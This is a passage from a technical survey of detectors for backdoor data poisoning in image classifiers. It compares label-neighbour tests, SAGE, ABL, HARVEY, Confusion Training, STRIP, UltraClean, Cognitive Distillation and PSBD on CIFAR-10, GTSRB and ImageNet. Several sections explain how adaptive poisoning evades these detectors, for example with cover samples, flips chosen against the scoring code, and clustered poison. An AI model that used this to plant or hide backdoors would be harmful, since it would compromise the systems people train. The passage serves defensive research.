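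Two features of the setup limit how far the result extends. DINOv2 classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly by comparing them with labelled neighbours, so its features already suit this kind of image, but it may be less useful for medical scans or other images unlike its training data. FLIP also puts no trigger in the training images. In a BadNets or blended attack, every poisoned image shares a visible pattern, which might lead DINOv2 to place them near one another.

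### What the label check costs compared with SPECTRE

The FLIP paper recommends SPECTRE, the detector based on whitening. The table compares it with the trimmed class-average test on DINOv2 vectors, after retraining. Each value is the average of three training runs.

| Attack and defence | Images removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck → deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck → deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
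| Truck → deer, class-average test | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog → cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog → cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog → cat, class-average test | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The class-average test did better on every measure while removing less than a third as much data. It was also faster, since computing the DINOv2 vectors took about 8% as long as one training run, whereas SPECTRE needs a fully trained model before it can start.

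Dey and Islam also measured how many clean images each method removes in catching 90% of the flipped labels. For truck → deer, the class-average test removed 69 and SPECTRE removed 8,555. For dog → cat, the class-average test removed 2,082, while SPECTRE did not reach 90% even after removing half of every class.

The truck → deer comparison exaggerates the difference in ranking quality. SPECTRE removed 10,000 images, including 1,445 of the 1,500 flipped labels, so it actually caught 96%. It also removes the same share of every class, because it runs without information about the target class. The "deer" class contained 1,209 of the flipped labels. To catch 90% overall, even with a perfect ranking, SPECTRE would have to remove about 17% of that class, and therefore about 17% of the whole dataset. Most of the clean images it removed were therefore lost because of the removal rule. When the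 experimenters supplied the target class in the dog → cat test, SPECTRE caught 83% of the flipped labels and removed only 1,739 clean images.

A defender couldn't stop at exactly 90% either, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong. A defender could instead remove every image whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours. With 20 DINOv2 neighbours, this rule removed the same numbers of images as in the table, 2,981 and 2,728, and caught 91.3% and 67.7% of the flipped labels. Its FPR was 3.3% to 3.5%, close to DINOv2's error rate of 3.7%. The false alarms are probably ordinary images that DINOv2 has trouble classifying, so they would remain at any poisoning rate. With 50 flipped labels instead of 1,500, the rule would still remove about 1,700 clean images, and its precision would be below 3%.

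### Better rankings and worse models

Dey and Islam also ran Confident Learning on the DINOv2 vectors and removed the same number of images with each test before retraining.

| Test | Truck → deer: average precision | Truck → deer: ASR | Dog → cat: AUROC | Dog → cat: average precision | Dog → cat: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.614 | 8.6% | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Class average | 0.968 | 0.4% | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
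| Class average, trimmed | 0.976 | 0.2% | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 51.3% | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

On dog → cat, Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than either class-average test but left an ASR more than twice as high. On a third pair, car → truck, its AUROC was slightly higher than the trimmed test's (0.961 against 0.959), but its average precision was much lower (0.480 against 0.789). AUROC is calculated over all pairs of poisoned and clean images, while the defender removes only the top 5% or 6% of the ranking.

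The results only partly support the stronger claim that detection scores in general don't predict protection. Average precision correctly ranks the class-average tests higher on both pairs. The reversal between the two class-average tests on dog → cat is only 2.7 percentage points, about the size of the variation between training runs. The Confident Learning result fits the claim better. Its average precision on truck → deer was almost as high as the neighbour test's, but it left an ASR of 51.3%, compared with 8.6% for the neighbour test. The flipped labels it missed may have been the more effective ones.

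In another experiment, the attacker had access to the defender's scoring code. The attacker chose flips that the class-average test would score as normal, and this test caught only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test caught 58.5%. When the attacker tried to evade the neighbour test instead, they could place only five flips under the same limit on suspicious scores, compared with 579 against the class-average test.

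Dey and Islam conclude from this experiment that removal saturates, meaning that past some point, catching more poison no longer lowers the ASR. When the defender could remove 5% of the data, the class-average test caught 28.4% of the flips designed to evade it and the neighbour test caught 45.0%. After retraining, the ASR was 24.2% with the class-average test and 22.2% with the neighbour test, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three runs each. Each test lowered the ASR by only 4 to 5 points compared with no removal.

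The results cover only two levels of removal, and both leave more than half of the flipped labels in place, so they are weak evidence for a general limit. They are consistent with a plateau in which enough poison remains at both levels to sustain the backdoor. Catching every flip would bring the ASR down to about 6.1%, the rate at which a network trained on entirely correct labels classifies triggered dogs as cats.

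How well the check works also depends on the classes. Dey and Islam counted the source-class images that an attacker could relabel where at least half of the image's neighbours already had the target label. For truck → deer there were none, and the class-average test eliminated the backdoor. Three other pairs had 72, 82 and 265 such images, and the ASR was still about 24% for each after the test. Of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, 29 have no such images, but they trained a model for only one of these, truck → deer. All the attacks changed 3% of the labels, so the study doesn't show how well the tests work with more or less poison.

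### When the neighbours are also poisoned

A neighbour test works as long as a poisoned image has mostly clean neighbours. As the attacker adds more poisoned images, more of its neighbours are also poisoned and share its false label, which makes that label look correct.

Suppose m poisoned images lie close together, far from everything else. Each has m − 1 neighbours that share its false label, so a majority rule flags it only if

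k > 2(m − 1).

With k = 20, 11 poisoned images are enough to keep one another from being flagged. The defender can raise k, but a clean image from a class of n images has at most n − 1 correctly labelled neighbours from its own class. If k is larger than 2(n − 1), the rule flags that image too. A safe value of k exists only if m, the number of poisoned images, is smaller than n for the smallest class.

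With K classes of equal size, this limit is a global poisoning rate of about 1/K, which is also the rate at which half of the target class is poisoned. In GTSRB, whose smallest classes have about 200 images, the limit is about 0.5%.

If the vectors come from a model that ignores the trigger, such as DINOv2 in the FLIP experiments, the poisoned images stay near their source class. The test's success then depends on the fraction of the source class that the attacker relabels. In dog → cat, this was 28% of the dogs, so a typical mislabelled dog would still have mostly correctly labelled dogs around it. At a global rate of 5%, with all the poison taken from one CIFAR-10 class, half of that class would be mislabelled and the test would start to flag the correctly labelled images instead. If the attacker drew poisoned images from many classes, this would happen only at a much higher global rate.

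Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, measured how the poisoning rate and k interact. They studied CLIP, which trains a model to match images with captions, so the data has no fixed classes. Their detectors measure how isolated an image is and don't check labels. One score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Two others, SLOF and DAO, compare that distance with the same distance for each neighbour.

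They computed the scores within random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs, usually with k = 16. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so the 16th neighbour of a poisoned image is almost certainly clean and far away. The average rises to about 20 at 1%, 102 at 5% and 205 at 10%. If poisoned images always clustered together, k = 16 should start to fail at around 1%.

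The detectors worked at higher poisoning rates than the counting argument predicts. With k = 16, SLOF and DAO remained fairly stable up to a rate of 5%, and the plain distance was the least sensitive to the rate. At 10%, raising k to 256 improved detection substantially, as the counting argument suggests it would, because 256 is just above the 205 poisoned images expected in a batch. The results at 1% to 5% were probably better than expected because the poisoned images cluster loosely. Huang and colleagues found that the region around them was sparser than the regions around clean images, so even a poisoned neighbour could be some distance away.

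Random batches also help keep k small. The dataset had 2.3 million pairs, so the 16th neighbour in a batch of 2,048 corresponds to roughly the 18,000th in the full data. A detector can therefore reach neighbours beyond thousands of poisoned images without finding thousands of neighbours for every image. The same approach could work for an ordinary classifier, but the limit set by small classes would remain, because sampling reduces the clean images of a rare class in the same proportion as the poisoned ones.

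### Comparing images with confirmed poison

Poisoned images cannot protect one another if only images of known status count as neighbours. This is how SAGE, the method from Han and colleagues, works. Its default setup on CIFAR-10 uses 22 images that an expert has checked: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The score is

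g = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and the weight wⱼ grows exponentially with similarity. SAGE removes an image if g is at least 0.5. It never compares the image with its label, so it can be used against clean-label attacks.

The table shows the ASR for four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images, or 10% of the target class.

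| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

SAGE did better than the other two methods on the three Wicked Oddities attacks, in which the attacker selects the most useful images of the target class to poison. But an ASR of 27% to 46% is still a working backdoor. The comparison also favours SAGE, because its defender starts with two confirmed poisoned images and so already knows there is an attack.

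Against the attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. The clean reference images had to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

They varied the strength of the perturbations and the composition of the checked set, but not the poisoning rate. Every CIFAR-10 test used 500 poisoned images. Their only other dataset, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes of 500 images each. They poisoned 250 of its images, which is half of a class if they all came from the same one, and SAGE found 126 of them. The lower TPR could be due to the larger poisoned share of the class, but the images and the number of classes also differed.

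## Detectors that use the course of training

Clustering and neighbour tests examine a network that has finished training. The training run also carries information, because a network fits some images much sooner than others. Most detectors that use the course of training treat an unusually fast drop in loss as a sign of poison. Jin and colleagues did the opposite. Their defence kept the low-loss half of each class as probably clean, and it apparently let through every poisoned image in two of the GTSRB attacks it was tested against.

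### Networks often learn the poison first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average training loss of poisoned and clean images. The loss on the poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases during the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. Their explanation is that a trigger is an easy shortcut to the target label, while a class like "dog" takes many epochs to learn because its images vary so much.

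With BadNets triggers, they also compared poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates. This may be largely because the network trains on more images with the trigger in each epoch. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 with the trigger at a 10% rate, and about one at 1%. At 0.1%, only about one batch in eight contains the trigger.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why it is not enough to stop training early and delete the images with the lowest loss. First, the loss on poisoned images falls quickly only on average, so some of them still have a high loss, and a few attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Second, many clean images also have a low loss by about epoch 20.

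### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) tries to keep the gap open for longer. It trains for 100 epochs in four stages:

1. For 20 epochs, replace each image's loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ, where γ is usually 0.5. Training lowers the loss of an image as usual while it is above γ, but raises it again once it falls below.
2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
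4. For the last 20 epochs, minimise the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%. This makes the network unlearn whatever the isolated images have in common.

A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%, so the first stage stops the probability for clean images from rising much higher. Li and colleagues say that poisoned images get past this limit because their loss falls so fast. This doesn't fully explain it, since training pushes their loss back up too. Perhaps one update changes the loss of every image that shares the trigger, so the whole group overshoots the threshold.

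The trap works very well against BadNets. At a 10% poisoning rate, all the isolated images were poisoned on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Without the trap, 26%, 89% and 21% were poisoned, respectively. Random selection would give 10%, so on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, most of the difference in learning speed between poisoned and clean images had disappeared by epoch 20.

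### What a 1% budget can hold

Perfect precision says nothing about how much poison the isolated set misses. If a detector can select a fraction b of the dataset and the global poisoning rate is r, then

TPR ≤ b/r when r is above b, and precision ≤ r/b when r is below b.

ABL's budget on CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which gives the following limits even for a perfect ranking.

| Global rate | Poisoned images | Highest possible TPR | Highest possible precision |
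|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 2% | 100% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the isolated 1% can contain at most a tenth of the poisoned images. The other 4,500 would make up 9.1% of the remaining data. When Li and colleagues deleted the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Isolating 20% lowered it to 11.2%, but at least 5,000 of those 10,000 images were clean.

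ABL avoids this limit because it doesn't delete any images. It needs only a sample of the poisoned images that is pure enough to use for unlearning the backdoor. The next table gives the ASR after ABL on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images isolated in every case. The Trojan attack uses a patch that the attacker optimises to activate particular neurons, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for every image.

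| Global rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blended | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

A higher poisoning rate makes ABL's isolation step easier but its unlearning step harder, and in these tests the second effect was larger. Performance declines gradually, with no reversal when poisoned images become the majority of the target class. ABL ranks images by loss over the whole dataset, which doesn't require identifying which of two groups in a class is clean. Li and colleagues add that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned.

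With a fixed budget, the network also unlearns 1% of its clean images when there is no poison. This lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on GTSRB and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset.

### HARVEY: a model that knows only the backdoor

HARVEY removes the fixed budget. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that a defender will find it easier to train a model that is good at the backdoor than one that is good at the clean task. They build such a model and use it as the reference for filtering:

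1. Train on the suspect data for 20 epochs. Take the half of the images with the lowest loss as the first suspect subset.
2. Train a second model on the suspect subset for 10 epochs, then spend one epoch raising its loss on the images that currently count as clean.
3. Score the whole dataset with this model. Images whose label gets a probability above about one half count as poisoned, and the rest count as clean.
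4. Take the half of the poisoned group with the lowest loss as the next suspect subset, topped up so that no class disappears. Go through steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds, training the same second model further each time.
5. Score the final poisoned group again with the second model as it was after the first round, and return the images to which that version gives a high loss.
6. Train the final model on everything that counts as clean.

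Each round of the loop increases theulterior share of poisoned images in the selected subset. If 10% of the training images are poisoned and nearly all of them are in the low-loss half, a subset drawn from that half is about 20% poisoned. A model trained on this subset learns the backdoor better and the clean task worse, so the next subset it selects contains a higher share of poisoned images.

Step 5 is included because, by the last round, the model is so biased towards the backdoor that most clean images of the target class also get a low loss. The first-round model can still distinguish these clean images from the poisoned ones because it has learned enough about ordinary images.

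Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of HARVEY's success to its loss function, reverse cross-entropy, which equals C(1 − p) for a constant C, where p is the probability the model gives to the image's label. But ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, also falls as p rises, so the two losses rank images identically and differ only in where the cutoff lies. The experiment that swapped in ordinary cross-entropy used a cutoff of 5.0, which treats an image as clean only if p is below 0.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.5 points, as one would expect from a rule that discards so many clean images. A cutoff of 0.69 would have split the images at p = 1/2.

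The next table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 when the poisoning rate doubled. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Attack | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% / 0.6% | 92.1% / 0.6% |
| Blended | 93.4% / 0.6% | 89.6% / 0.1% |
| Input-aware | 93.1% / 0.8% | 91.2% / 1.6% |
| WaNet | 93.6% / 1.2% | 89.6% / 0.5% |

HARVEY stopped all four attacks at both rates, and Zhao and Wressnegger report that it also did so below 10% without harming accuracy. The 4-point drop in accuracy at 20% is large for CIFAR-10, although they call it slight. Some loss is unavoidable because the poisoned images replace clean ones, so even a perfect filter would leave 40,000 images at 20%, compared with 45,000 at 10%. But that applies equally to BadNets, where accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, so the extra loss with the blended attack and WaNet probably comes from clean images that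 HARVEY removed by mistake.

Even at a 10% poisoning rate, HARVEY removed a fair number of clean images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a widely used mid-sized network, its reported precision and true positive rate imply that it flagged about 4,000 under BadNets and about 2,400 under WaNet.

Detection was easier on GTSRB. The table shows results at a 10% poisoning rate, alongside ABL's results in the same tests. Each cell gives the result for a small network (WRN-16-1) first, then for ResNet18. The FPR is again calculated from precision and TPR.

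| Attack | HARVEY, TPR | HARVEY, FPR | HARVEY, ASR | ABL, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9%, 100% | 1.1%, 0.5% | 0%, 0% | 0.1%, 0% |
| Trojan | 99.1%, 100% | 1.2%, 0.5% | 0.1%, 0% | 0.2%, 0% |
| Blended | 100%, 100% | 5.3%, 0.6% | 0%, 0% | 31.7%, 97.7% |
| Input-aware | 99.95%, 100% | 5.1%, 0.3% | 0%, 0% | 3.9%, 11.3% |
| WaNet | 97.3%, 100% | 5.3%, 0.5% | 0.9%, 0% | 5.6%, 99.9% |

On GTSRB, a 10% rate means about 3,900 poisoned images, more than the genuine images in any class. So most of the target class was poisoned in all of these tests, which would defeat a rule that deletes the smaller cluster. HARVEY still found at least 97% of the poisoned images. On Tiny ImageNet, the same rate means about 95% of the target class is poisoned, and HARVEY found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in all five dirty-label attacks.

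These are the developers' own tests. HARVEY needs no clean images. Running it and training the final model together take a little under twice as long as ordinary training.

### Confusion Training

Instead of waiting for the poison to become easier to learn than the clean data, a defender can make the clean data harder to learn. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, do this with a second, deliberate poisoning. The defender needs a small set of images known to be free of triggers. The method, Confusion Training, works as follows:

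1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual.
2. Continue training for 6,000 steps. At each step, combine a batch of suspect images with a batch of clean images that carry random wrong labels. Draw new wrong labels every time.
3. Keep the suspect images with the lowest loss, and repeat from step 1 with this smaller set. Over six rounds, the set shrinks from the whole dataset to half, a fifth and eventually a hundredth of it.
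4. Use the final network to look for classes that seem to contain two groups of images.
5. In those classes, flag every image for which the network predicts the label it carries.

The loss at each step is

[ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1)·ℓ(mislabelled clean batch)] / λ,

with λ = 20, so the mislabelled images have 95% of the weight. They teach the network that a picture of a stop sign could be anything except a stop sign. They never contain the trigger, so nothing contradicts the link between trigger and target class. At the end, the network should give the wrong answer for most clean training images and the attacker's answer for poisoned ones.

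Changing the wrong labels at every step matters because a network could memorise fixed ones. It could then memorise the suspect data too, and step 5 would flag everything. Excluding the correct label also helps, since random guessing among ten classes would match a clean image's label 10% of the time.

The last round trains on only 1% of the data. Unlike the fraction that ABL isolates, this 1% does not limit how many images can be flagged, because the final network checks the whole dataset. Training on a small subset helps most at low poisoning rates. If 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, a 500-image subset containing all of them would raise their share from 0.1% to 10%.

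For each attack, Qi and colleagues tried to pick the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high ASR. The Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend attacks in the table use cover samples to stop poisoned images from forming a separate group. The precision is calculated from the other columns and is approximate because the FPRs are rounded.

| Dataset and attack | Global rate | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
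| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 0.3% | 100% | 1.5% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 96.2% | 3.5% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 94% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 94.2% | 2.6% | 10% |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 0.5% | 98.5% | 2.4% | 17% |
| GTSRB, blended | 1% | 100% | 0.4% | 72% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 5% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 90% |
| ILSVRC2012, BadNets | 1% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 91% |
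| ILSVRC2012, blended | 1% | 100% | 0.1% | 91% |

These TPRs are high for such low rates, and Confusion Training was the only detector in the study to find more than 80% of the poison in every test. The rows differ in both attack and rate, so they don't isolate the effect of the rate. Qi and colleagues tested this separately on CIFAR-10, with rates from 0.1% to 10%. The TPR stayed close to 100% for most attacks. It dropped somewhat at 0.1% for four attacks, including the input-aware attack and both Adap attacks. For Adap-Patch it also dropped at high rates.

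The ILSVRC2012 tests cover all 1,000 classes. At a 1% poisoning rate, about 91% of the target class is poisoned, and Confusion Training still found nearly all the poison. Its false positive rate of 0.1% amounts to roughly 1,270 clean images, about as many as one class contains. Since the method flags images only in the classes it suspects, these could be most of the genuine images of the target class. This is plausible because the 1% of the data used in the last round equals the number of poisoned images, and a network trained on those images would be given almost no label except the target. Losing one class out of 1,000 would lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 points, too little to reveal the problem. The published averages can't confirm or rule this out.

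### How many clean images it needs

The clean set had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 5,000 for ILSVRC2012, or about five per class. The defender does not have to label these images, because the network from step 1 can supply approximate labels, but someone still has to guarantee that the images contain no triggers.

With only 250 clean images on CIFAR-10, the TPR stayed fairly high, at 84.3% for Adap-Patch and above 92% for the other attacks. The FPR worsened more, ranging from 2.0% to 21.4%. On a dataset without poison it was 12.5%, compared with 2.2% when using the full clean set. A small clean set represents ordinary images less well, so the network can still fit many of the suspect ones. At an FPR of 21.4%, the defender discards over 10,000 clean images to find 150 poisoned ones.

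The method gave stable results with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, a small network, but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train. The whole procedure took about twice as long as spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, 150 minutes compared with 77.

Qi and colleagues tested attacks that might defeat the method. In one, the trigger changes each class's label to the next one in the list. Because the false label depends on the true class, scrambling the clean task could also scramble the backdoor. The TPR fell to 86.6%. In another, the trigger was image rotation, which adds no pattern to the image, and the TPR was 83.6%. Both attacks had a poisoning rate of 1%.

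### ASSET and Telltale

ASSET, which Pan, Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, also uses a small clean set but does not mislabel it. It trains a network to have a low loss on the clean set and a high loss on the suspect data. The two goals cancel out for clean images, but only the second applies to poisoned images, which therefore end up with a high loss.

The cancellation makes ASSET sensitive to the poisoning rate. Let c be the average loss on clean images and q the average loss on poisoned ones. If the clean set is representative, the quantity to minimise is

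c − [(1 − r)c + rq] = r(c − q).

The pressure to separate the groups is proportional to the poisoning rate r, so it is a hundredth as strong at 0.1% as at 10%. ASSET compensates with an inner step that picks the likely poisoned images out of each batch, then applies the second goal to those.

Telltale (NDSS 2025) records each image's loss throughout training, converts each loss curve into a frequency spectrum, and looks for images whose spectra differ from the rest. This uses more information than ABL, which ranks images at a single point in training. Two images can have the same loss at epoch 20 even if one's loss fell within two epochs and the other's fell slowly and unevenly. In principle, Telltale could therefore detect poisoned images that a network learns slowly, as long as their loss curves are still distinctive.

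### Slow poison and fast clean images

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot evade ABL by making the trigger harder to learn, because the attack would then be weak or need more poison. Their results only partly support this, since two of the nine attacks they tried had an ASR above 99% even though the loss on their poisoned images fell more slowly than for most of the others. One was a clean-label attack with a faint striped pattern, and the other hid its trigger in the network's representations. ABL stopped both, but a backdoor can evidently work without being among the fastest to learn.

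In a harder test, Qi and colleagues ran ABL on CIFAR-10 with several attacks at the same poisoning rate of 0.3%, isolating 0.1% of the data with a similar loss trap.

| Attack | ASR after ABL |
|---|---|
| Trojan | 3.3% |
| Blended | 6.9% |
| BadNets | 7.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 95.1% |
| Input-aware | 95.8% |
| TaCT | 99.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 99.9% |

The poisoning rate was the same for all seven attacks, so it alone cannot explain why ABL stopped only three of them. Those three use a fixed trigger that is always paired with the target class. In the other four, either the trigger changes from image to image or some images, called cover samples, contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to learn when the trigger indicates the target class, which takes longer.

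The poisoning rate probably still contributes. In Li and colleagues' tests, ABL reduced the ASR of the input-aware attack to 13.4% at a 1% rate. The network may need enough poisoned examples to learn a difficult trigger early enough for ABL to detect it. However, the two groups used different networks and settings.

On GTSRB, the results varied from run to run. Against the striped clean-label attack, the average ASR after ABL was 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 49.2 points over three runs. A spread that large means ABL worked in some runs and failed in others, so a defender learns little about its reliability from a single run.

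These detectors can also mistake clean images for poison if the network learns them quickly. When ABL ran on CIFAR-10 without its loss trap, about three-quarters of the images it isolated were clean. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on this problem by replacing part of the clean data with copies of one clean aeroplane photograph, which a network can learn as easily as a trigger. HARVEY still removed nearly all the poison, and the ASR stayed below 3%. But it discarded more clean images in most of these tests, and clean accuracy fell from over 93% to between 88.1% and 92.3%.

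GTSRB's tracks contain repeated images of the same sign, which makes them a natural version of this attack, though the effect seems mild. Even without the trap, 89% of the images that ABL isolated on GTSRB were poisoned, a far higher share than on the other two datasets.

DBD, a defence from 2022, assumes that a network learns poisoned images slowly, and its uneven results are the strongest evidence that learning speed is an unreliable guide to which images are poisoned. It first trains the network's features without labels, so that a triggered image should stay close to others of its true class. It then fits only the last layer to the labels for ten epochs and treats the half of the data with the highest loss as suspect. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on GTSRB, all at a 10% poisoning rate, the suspect half contained between 60% and 100% of the poison with ResNet18 under the five dirty-label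 attacks. With the small network, it contained between 0.5% and 85%, whereas a random half would contain 50%.

On Tiny ImageNet the assumption failed. Under the same five attacks, the suspect half contained only between 0.4% and 4.1% of the poisoned images, so almost all of them were in the half that DBD trusted. The high poisoning rate may be the cause, because the target label appears on about 10,000 images and every other label on at most 500, and a last layer trained for only ten epochs will tend to learn the most common label first. A defender who looks only at the losses therefore can't be sure whether the poisoned images have the highest or the lowest losses. Confusion Training reduces this uncertainty by making the clean images hard to fit, but it requires the defender to collect a clean set.

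## Detectors that alter the image and watch the prediction

The loss on a training image shows how well a network fits it, but not which part of the image the prediction depends on. To test that, a defender can change the image, or the network that processes it, and check whether the prediction reacts as it would for a clean image. RPP does this with random noise, while STRIP, SCALE-UP, UltraClean, Cognitive Distillation and PSBD use other changes. All of them score one image at a time and need a network that has learned the backdoor from the suspect data.

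### Overlaying and brightening

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, wanted to catch triggered images as they reach a deployed model. Later studies apply the same test to training images:

1. Blend the image with N other images, one at a time.
2. Run the network on all N blends.
3. Measure how much the predictions vary, using entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same.
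4. Flag the image if its entropy is at or below a threshold.

In one example, a small square in the corner of a handwritten 8 made a backdoored network predict 7, and the network still predicted 7 after the 8 was blended with other digits. Without the square, each blend led to a different prediction. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed less than 1% of triggered images overall on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

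SCALE-UP, which Guo, Li and colleagues published in 2023, makes several copies of an image, multiplying the pixel values by a different factor in each and capping them at the maximum brightness. It flags the image as suspicious if the fraction of copies that keep the original prediction is above a threshold. A black-and-white patch stays unchanged because black remains at zero and white is already at the cap, but the multiplication can alter a faint or coloured trigger.

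### Denoising

STRIP and SCALE-UP treat a stable prediction as suspicious. Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, do the reverse, because they expect denoising to disturb the trigger more than the object. They make two denoised copies of each image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and a non-local mean filter replaces it with an average over similar-looking regions. If v, v₁ and v₂ are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two copies, the score is

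s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The defender removes a fixed fraction of the dataset with the highest scores, up to 30% in the experiments.

The results depended heavily on the filter. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the data removed, the median filter alone found 96.8% of the poisoned images, while the mean filter alone found 1.5%. Random removal would have found 30%. The patch evidently survived the mean filter and kept the prediction stable, so the poisoned images got some of the lowest scores in the dataset. STRIP's rule, which treats a stable prediction as a sign of poison, would have suited that filter better. Whether that rule is right therefore depends on whether the alteration destroys the trigger, which the defender has never seen.

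With both filters, UltraClean found 94% to 99.8% of the poisoned images in four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The detection rates differ by multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests that there were 5,000 poisoned images, or 10% of the training set. If so, removing 30% of the dataset discards at least 10,000 clean images.

### The smallest part that preserves the output

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, look for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce the network's output. (Some of them later worked on the CLIP study.) Their method, Cognitive Distillation, learns a mask m for each image x, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, that minimises

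‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m), where x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·δ.

Here f is the network's output, and δ is a random colour that fills in the hidden pixels and changes at every step. The first term keeps the output the same and the second keeps the mask small. The total variation term, TV, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The score is ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask's values, and a low score is suspicious. For training data, Huang and colleagues suggest flagging images whose scores lie well below the mean or median.

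The masks of poisoned images were small even when the trigger covered the whole picture. To check that these small patterns were enough for the attacks to work, Huang and colleagues kept only the part of each trigger under the mask and trained new networks on the resulting images. The trimmed versions of the full-image triggers altered about 40% of the picture, and the attacks worked almost as well as before.

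At a 5% poisoning rate, the method's average AUROC over 14 combinations of dataset and attack was 0.965, compared with 0.786 for STRIP. But it performed poorly in some cases. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was above 0.96 with four networks but only 0.741 with a fifth, which had 101 layers, although the backdoor worked every time.

Learning a mask takes 100 optimisation steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass. That is about as many passes as training for 100 epochs, which is practical on CIFAR-10 but takes a lot of compute on the full ILSVRC2012.

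### Switching off neurons

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, leave the image alone and alter the network. (They are not the group behind ABL.) They use dropout, which switches off neurons at random. Networks normally use it only during training, if at all, but PSBD applies it when the finished network makes predictions:

1. Train a network on the suspect data without dropout.
2. Run it with dropout at different rates, and record the shift ratio, which is how often the predicted class changes. Choose a rate at which the ratio is about 0.8 for a set of clean validation images and differs most between those images and the training set.
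3. Score each image by PSU(x) = P(x) − P̄(x), where P(x) is the probability of the predicted class without dropout and P̄(x) is the average probability of that same class over three runs with dropout.
4. Flag the image if its score is below the 25th percentile of the scores for the validation images.

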